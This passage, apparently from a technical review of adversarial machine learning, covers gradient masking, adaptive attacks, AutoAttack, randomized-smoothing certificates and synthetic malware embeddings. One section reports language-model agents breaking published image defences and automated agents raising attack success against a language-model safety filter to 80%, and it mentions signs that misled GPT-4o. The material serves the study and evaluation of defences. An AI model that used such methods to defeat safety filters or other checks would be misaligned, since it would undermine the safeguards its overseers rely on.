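Rullo argues that adversarially altered malware makes poor training data, particularly for new malware families. With only a few known samples, the attack may produce too few variants, or variants that are nearly identical. It also needs a well-trained detector to attack, which a defender may not yet have for a new family. The altered samples tend to lie close to the detector's decision boundary, so the detector learns little about malware that differs more. He adds that earlier tests of adversarial training for malware used the same attacks for training and testing. One study that did test other attacks found that the training helped in some cases but gave no consistent protection.

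Rullo's alternative, Phantomware, creates synthetic embeddings and no files at all. A pretrained detector turns each file into a vector of numbers. Phantomware takes the vectors of typical harmless files, moves them in directions that distinguish malware from harmless software, and labels the results as malware. In outline, a synthetic example is

z = h + t · u

where h is the vector of a harmless file, u is a direction typical of the malware family, and t is the distance moved. The defender then trains the detector further on these vectors. Since Phantomware doesn't search for evasive files, it can always produce as many varied examples as the defender wants.

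Rullo reports that training on synthetic examples improved detection of both new variants and adversarially altered malware, which suggests that the examples don't have to correspond to working files. But real malware may not appear where the synthetic examples lie. Some harmless programs may lie there instead, causing false alarms. An attacker may also find an edit that moves a malicious file's vector among those of harmless files, where further training on the same vectors can't separate them.

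### Faces and driving

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues successfully hardened face recognition against privacy cloaks by training on cloaked faces. The defender in this case is the recognition company, which has an unusual advantage because it trains its model after users have committed to their cloaks. At a passport gate, the developers train the model first, and an attacker can then design a patch or a pair of glasses against the finished system.

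Face recognition also needs a different training objective, because the network outputs an embedding instead of a class. An attack used in training could push the embeddings of two photographs of the same person apart or pull the embeddings of different people together. Training against the first kind of attack makes the network more tolerant of changes in a face, which could make impersonation easier if the network becomes too tolerant. A developer would have to test the network against both kinds.

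The lidar detectors tested on Waymo recordings showed a similar trade-off between missing real cars and reporting phantom ones. Training a detector only on hidden cars might therefore make it more likely to report phantom cars.

The objective doesn't cover other attacks on vehicles, such as the stripes that mislead stereo cameras and the written signs that GPT-4o followed, because these don't depend on small changes in pixels.

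### A guess about the attacker

Whoever trains the model has to choose the set of allowed changes, Δ, before knowing what an attacker will do. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually limit the change to each pixel value to 8/255 because the benchmark does, and nothing suggests that real attackers keep to that limit. If Δ is too narrow, an attacker can use changes outside it. If Δ is too wide, the model loses accuracy by learning to resist changes that nobody will make, and Δ may include changes that alter the true class. The choice of attack algorithm for training is also a guess, as McFadden and colleagues' comparison shows, because a poor algorithm leaves parts of Δ untested.

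Adversarial training can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack defeats an ordinary network on every image with changes of at most 8/255. The same attack fails on almost three-quarters of the images against the best robust network, so an attacker has to make larger changes, which people or other software are more likely to notice. For Android malware, the attacker has to find pieces of code that the defender hasn't trained on and check that they work in a malicious app. The added difficulty depends on how easily the attacker can find new code, and harmless apps contain a great deal of it. The defender can respond by collecting code from the same apps and repeating the adversarial training each month.

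## How robustness is tested and what can be proved

Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so robust accuracy measured with attacks, including the CIFAR-10 record of 73.7%, is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Better attacks have reduced the measured robust accuracy of some published defences to zero.

### Defences that hide the gradient

PGD needs an input gradient that points towards higher loss. Gradient masking occurs when a defence spoils this gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose we modify the earlier three-feature classifier so that it rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before computing its score. The input (1.0, 0.2, 0.4) still scores 0.7. Rounding removes any tiny change to its features, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input. A test with PGD would find no errors, but the earlier adversarial example, (0.8, 0.4, 0.2),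 is unchanged by rounding and still scores −0.1.

An attacker can find this example by running the classifier with rounding but computing the gradient as if there were none. This works because rounding changes the input only slightly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique and described two other ways that defences spoil gradients. Some defences add randomness, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. Averaging the gradient over many runs solves this, as it did for the printed turtle. Other defences pass the input through a long chain of computations, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it extremely large.

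They then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that all claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%, while staying within the budgets the defences' developers had chosen. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

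- A single-step attack works better than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random changes find errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs, although it could replace the whole image.

The first sign applies only to white-box attacks, since single-step attacks often transfer better than iterative ones. A defence can also mask gradients without showing any of the five signs. Some researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as conclusive, which Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticized in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

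### Attacks designed for a particular defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no developers tested their defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. The researchers re-tested 13 recent defences from major conferences and defeated all of them, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

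The original tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximized a loss that was a poor measure of whether the attack had succeeded. As the cross-entropy example showed, a correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one, so even a perfect search for the highest loss may end at an input the model classifies correctly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Training against a weak attack produces a model that can't resist stronger ones.

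Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than sampling them at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defence fails. But they reported on every defence they selected, whatever the outcome.

These tests assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except any random numbers it draws while running. A defence that relies on a secret, such as the key that protects Gmail's file-type model, needs a separate test against attackers who don't know the secret.

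### AutoAttack

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, and two teams may get different results for the same defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a uniform test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One maximizes cross-entropy. The other lowers a scaled margin, which is usually the correct class's lead over another class divided by a measure of how far apart the scores are. In the simplest version, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, its decisions and the scaled margin stay the same, but the probability of the top class rises from 0.87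 to a value the computer rounds to 1, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three defended networks still classified correctly, with a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Claimed | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, scaled margin | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
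|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| A replacement for the usual training loss | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks nearly agree and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is weaker, as expected if the gradients are useful. The second network looks very robust if tested only with cross-entropy, but has no robustness under the scaled margin. The third keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the input can make its output jump. Square Attack does better on this network than any of the gradient attacks, which is one of the signs of gradient masking.

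Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks whose defences don't use randomness. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13. The original test of the remaining network used an attack that needed far more computation, and the two results differed by only 0.03 points. AutoAttack also found a lower accuracy in all nine tests of randomized defences, including one where the accuracy was 9.9% instead of the claimed 47.6%.

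AutoAttack makes results comparable and catches many weak defences, but Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimal test. Its attacks aren't adapted to the defence, so it can overestimate robustness, as it did by about two percentage points for MeanSparse. RobustBench therefore lists the result of the strongest known attack beside the AutoAttack score, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

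### Language-model agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but that was before there were language-model agents, which can read a defence's code, write an attack and run it. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on published image defences in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark with 51 implementations from research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They suggest counting a defence as broken when an attack cuts its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

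| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Old and badly documented code explains part of the gap. In an earlier round of tests, Carlini and colleagues found that no agent could break any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents called functions that this version doesn't have. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. The researchers also helped the agents by dividing the task into four steps, and general-purpose coding agents without this structure broke no defences.

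These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved on more than 30 existing attacks against language models. Their best attack on one safety filter succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods.

Evaluation may still be getting harder overall, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, published in 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. For an image classifier, a program can check whether the change is within the budget and the answer is wrong. An attacker can type anything into a language model, and researchers often use another language model, which may itself be fooled, to judge whether the output is harmful. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat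 an earlier test. Rando and colleagues add that people still find better attacks on language models than automated search does, whereas automated search finds better attacks on image classifiers.

This argument concerns language models, but parts of it apply to the systems in earlier sections. For example, commercial face-recognition services can also change without notice, and there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may write on a road sign.

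### Randomized smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no change of a stated kind can alter a model's answer on a particular input. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and have a certificate is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein report a network trained on handwritten digits whose robust accuracy is proved to be at least 93.32%. AutoAttack shows that it is at most 93.96%, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

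Such proofs are difficult for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that randomized smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet at the time. The method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer.

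Suppose the network gives the top class on a share p of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 distance r, the share for that class is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. The worst case is a flat decision boundary directly in the attacker's path, as in Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error. Every other shape of boundary leaves the top class with at least as large a share, so this formula is a guarantee. The class keeps its majority until the share falls to one half, which gives the certified radius

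R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The classifier still assigns at least 91% of the copies to the top class after a change of length 0.5, and at least 63% after a change of length 1.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. The defender uses one batch of noisy copies to identify the likely top class and a fresh batch to calculate a lower bound on p. If the network assigns all n copies in the second batch to that class and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the bound is 0.001^(1/n). Showing that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies, all assigned to that class. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes.

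Running the network 688 times is practical for a single photograph, but a camera that records 20 frames per second would need almost 14,000 runs per second. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the radius. With σ = 0.5, even if the network classified all 100,000 noisy copies the same way, the certified radius would be only about 1.9. Adding more noise also gives a larger radius for the same p, but it hides details that the network needs, so accuracy falls.

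Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, whereas an ordinary network, Inception-v3, classifies 78% of unaltered images correctly. Part of the gap is images that the smoothed classifier gets right but can't certify at this radius. The radius is also small. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values alters each by a third of one brightness level. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large perturbations. However, a better attack can lower a robust accuracy measured by testing, but not a certified one.

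### Certificates for patches and file edits

A defender can sometimes prove that a patch of a given size won't change an image's classification, whatever is printed on it, by limiting how much of the evidence the patch can touch. Suppose the defender classifies 224 versions of an image 224 pixels wide and chooses the class with the most votes. Each version shows only a vertical band of 19 columns, starting at a different column and wrapping around from the right edge to the left. A patch 32 columns wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. Each altered band can move one vote from the correct class to another, reducing the lead by two, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe wherever the patch goes. An image with 170 votes for "stop sign" and 40 for the runner-up can be certified, but one with 150 and 60 can't. The method requires 224 classifications per image, and accuracy falls because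 each one uses only about 8% of the picture.

A certificate for files has to account for inserted bytes, which shift everything after them. One approach randomly deletes most of the bytes from each of many copies of the file, then classifies the copies. Suppose each byte has a 99% chance of deletion, and the classifier labels 95% of the copies of a malicious file as malicious. If an attacker inserts 20 bytes, all 20 are deleted from about 82% of the copies (0.99²⁰), and those copies look just like copies of the original. At least 78% of all copies (0.95 × 0.82) are therefore still labeled malicious, so the majority verdict can't change. The same calculation certifies up to 63 inserted bytes. As with patches, the guarantee requires many classifications, and it reduces accuracy somewhat because the classifier sees only about 1% of the bytes in each copy.

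### Changes that a certificate doesn't cover

Each of these certificates covers a particular kind of change, and an attacker can use a different kind. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each. This gives an L2 distance of 1.73, which is outside the radius of 1.16. The patch certificate would cover that pixel but not a faint change to the whole image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with other kinds of noise, which certifies regions of other shapes, but the defender has to choose the shape in advance.

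Attackers can also make changes larger than the certified size. In the transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which allowed changes of up to 16/255 per value, a network defended by smoothing misclassified 26.2% of images under the plain ten-step attack and 43.1% under a stronger one. Changing every value by 16/255 gives an L2 length of about 24, far beyond the radii above. For malware, 63 bytes is far fewer than the 1,000 or more that an attacker can change in many file formats without breaking the file.

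A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog enough that 99% of the noisy copies come out as "cat", the smoothed classifier will certify "cat" with a radius of 1.16. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* uses the radius certified for the wrong class to measure an attack's strength. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which targets certified defences. Such an attack is consistent with the proof, which covers only changes within the radius certified around the original image.
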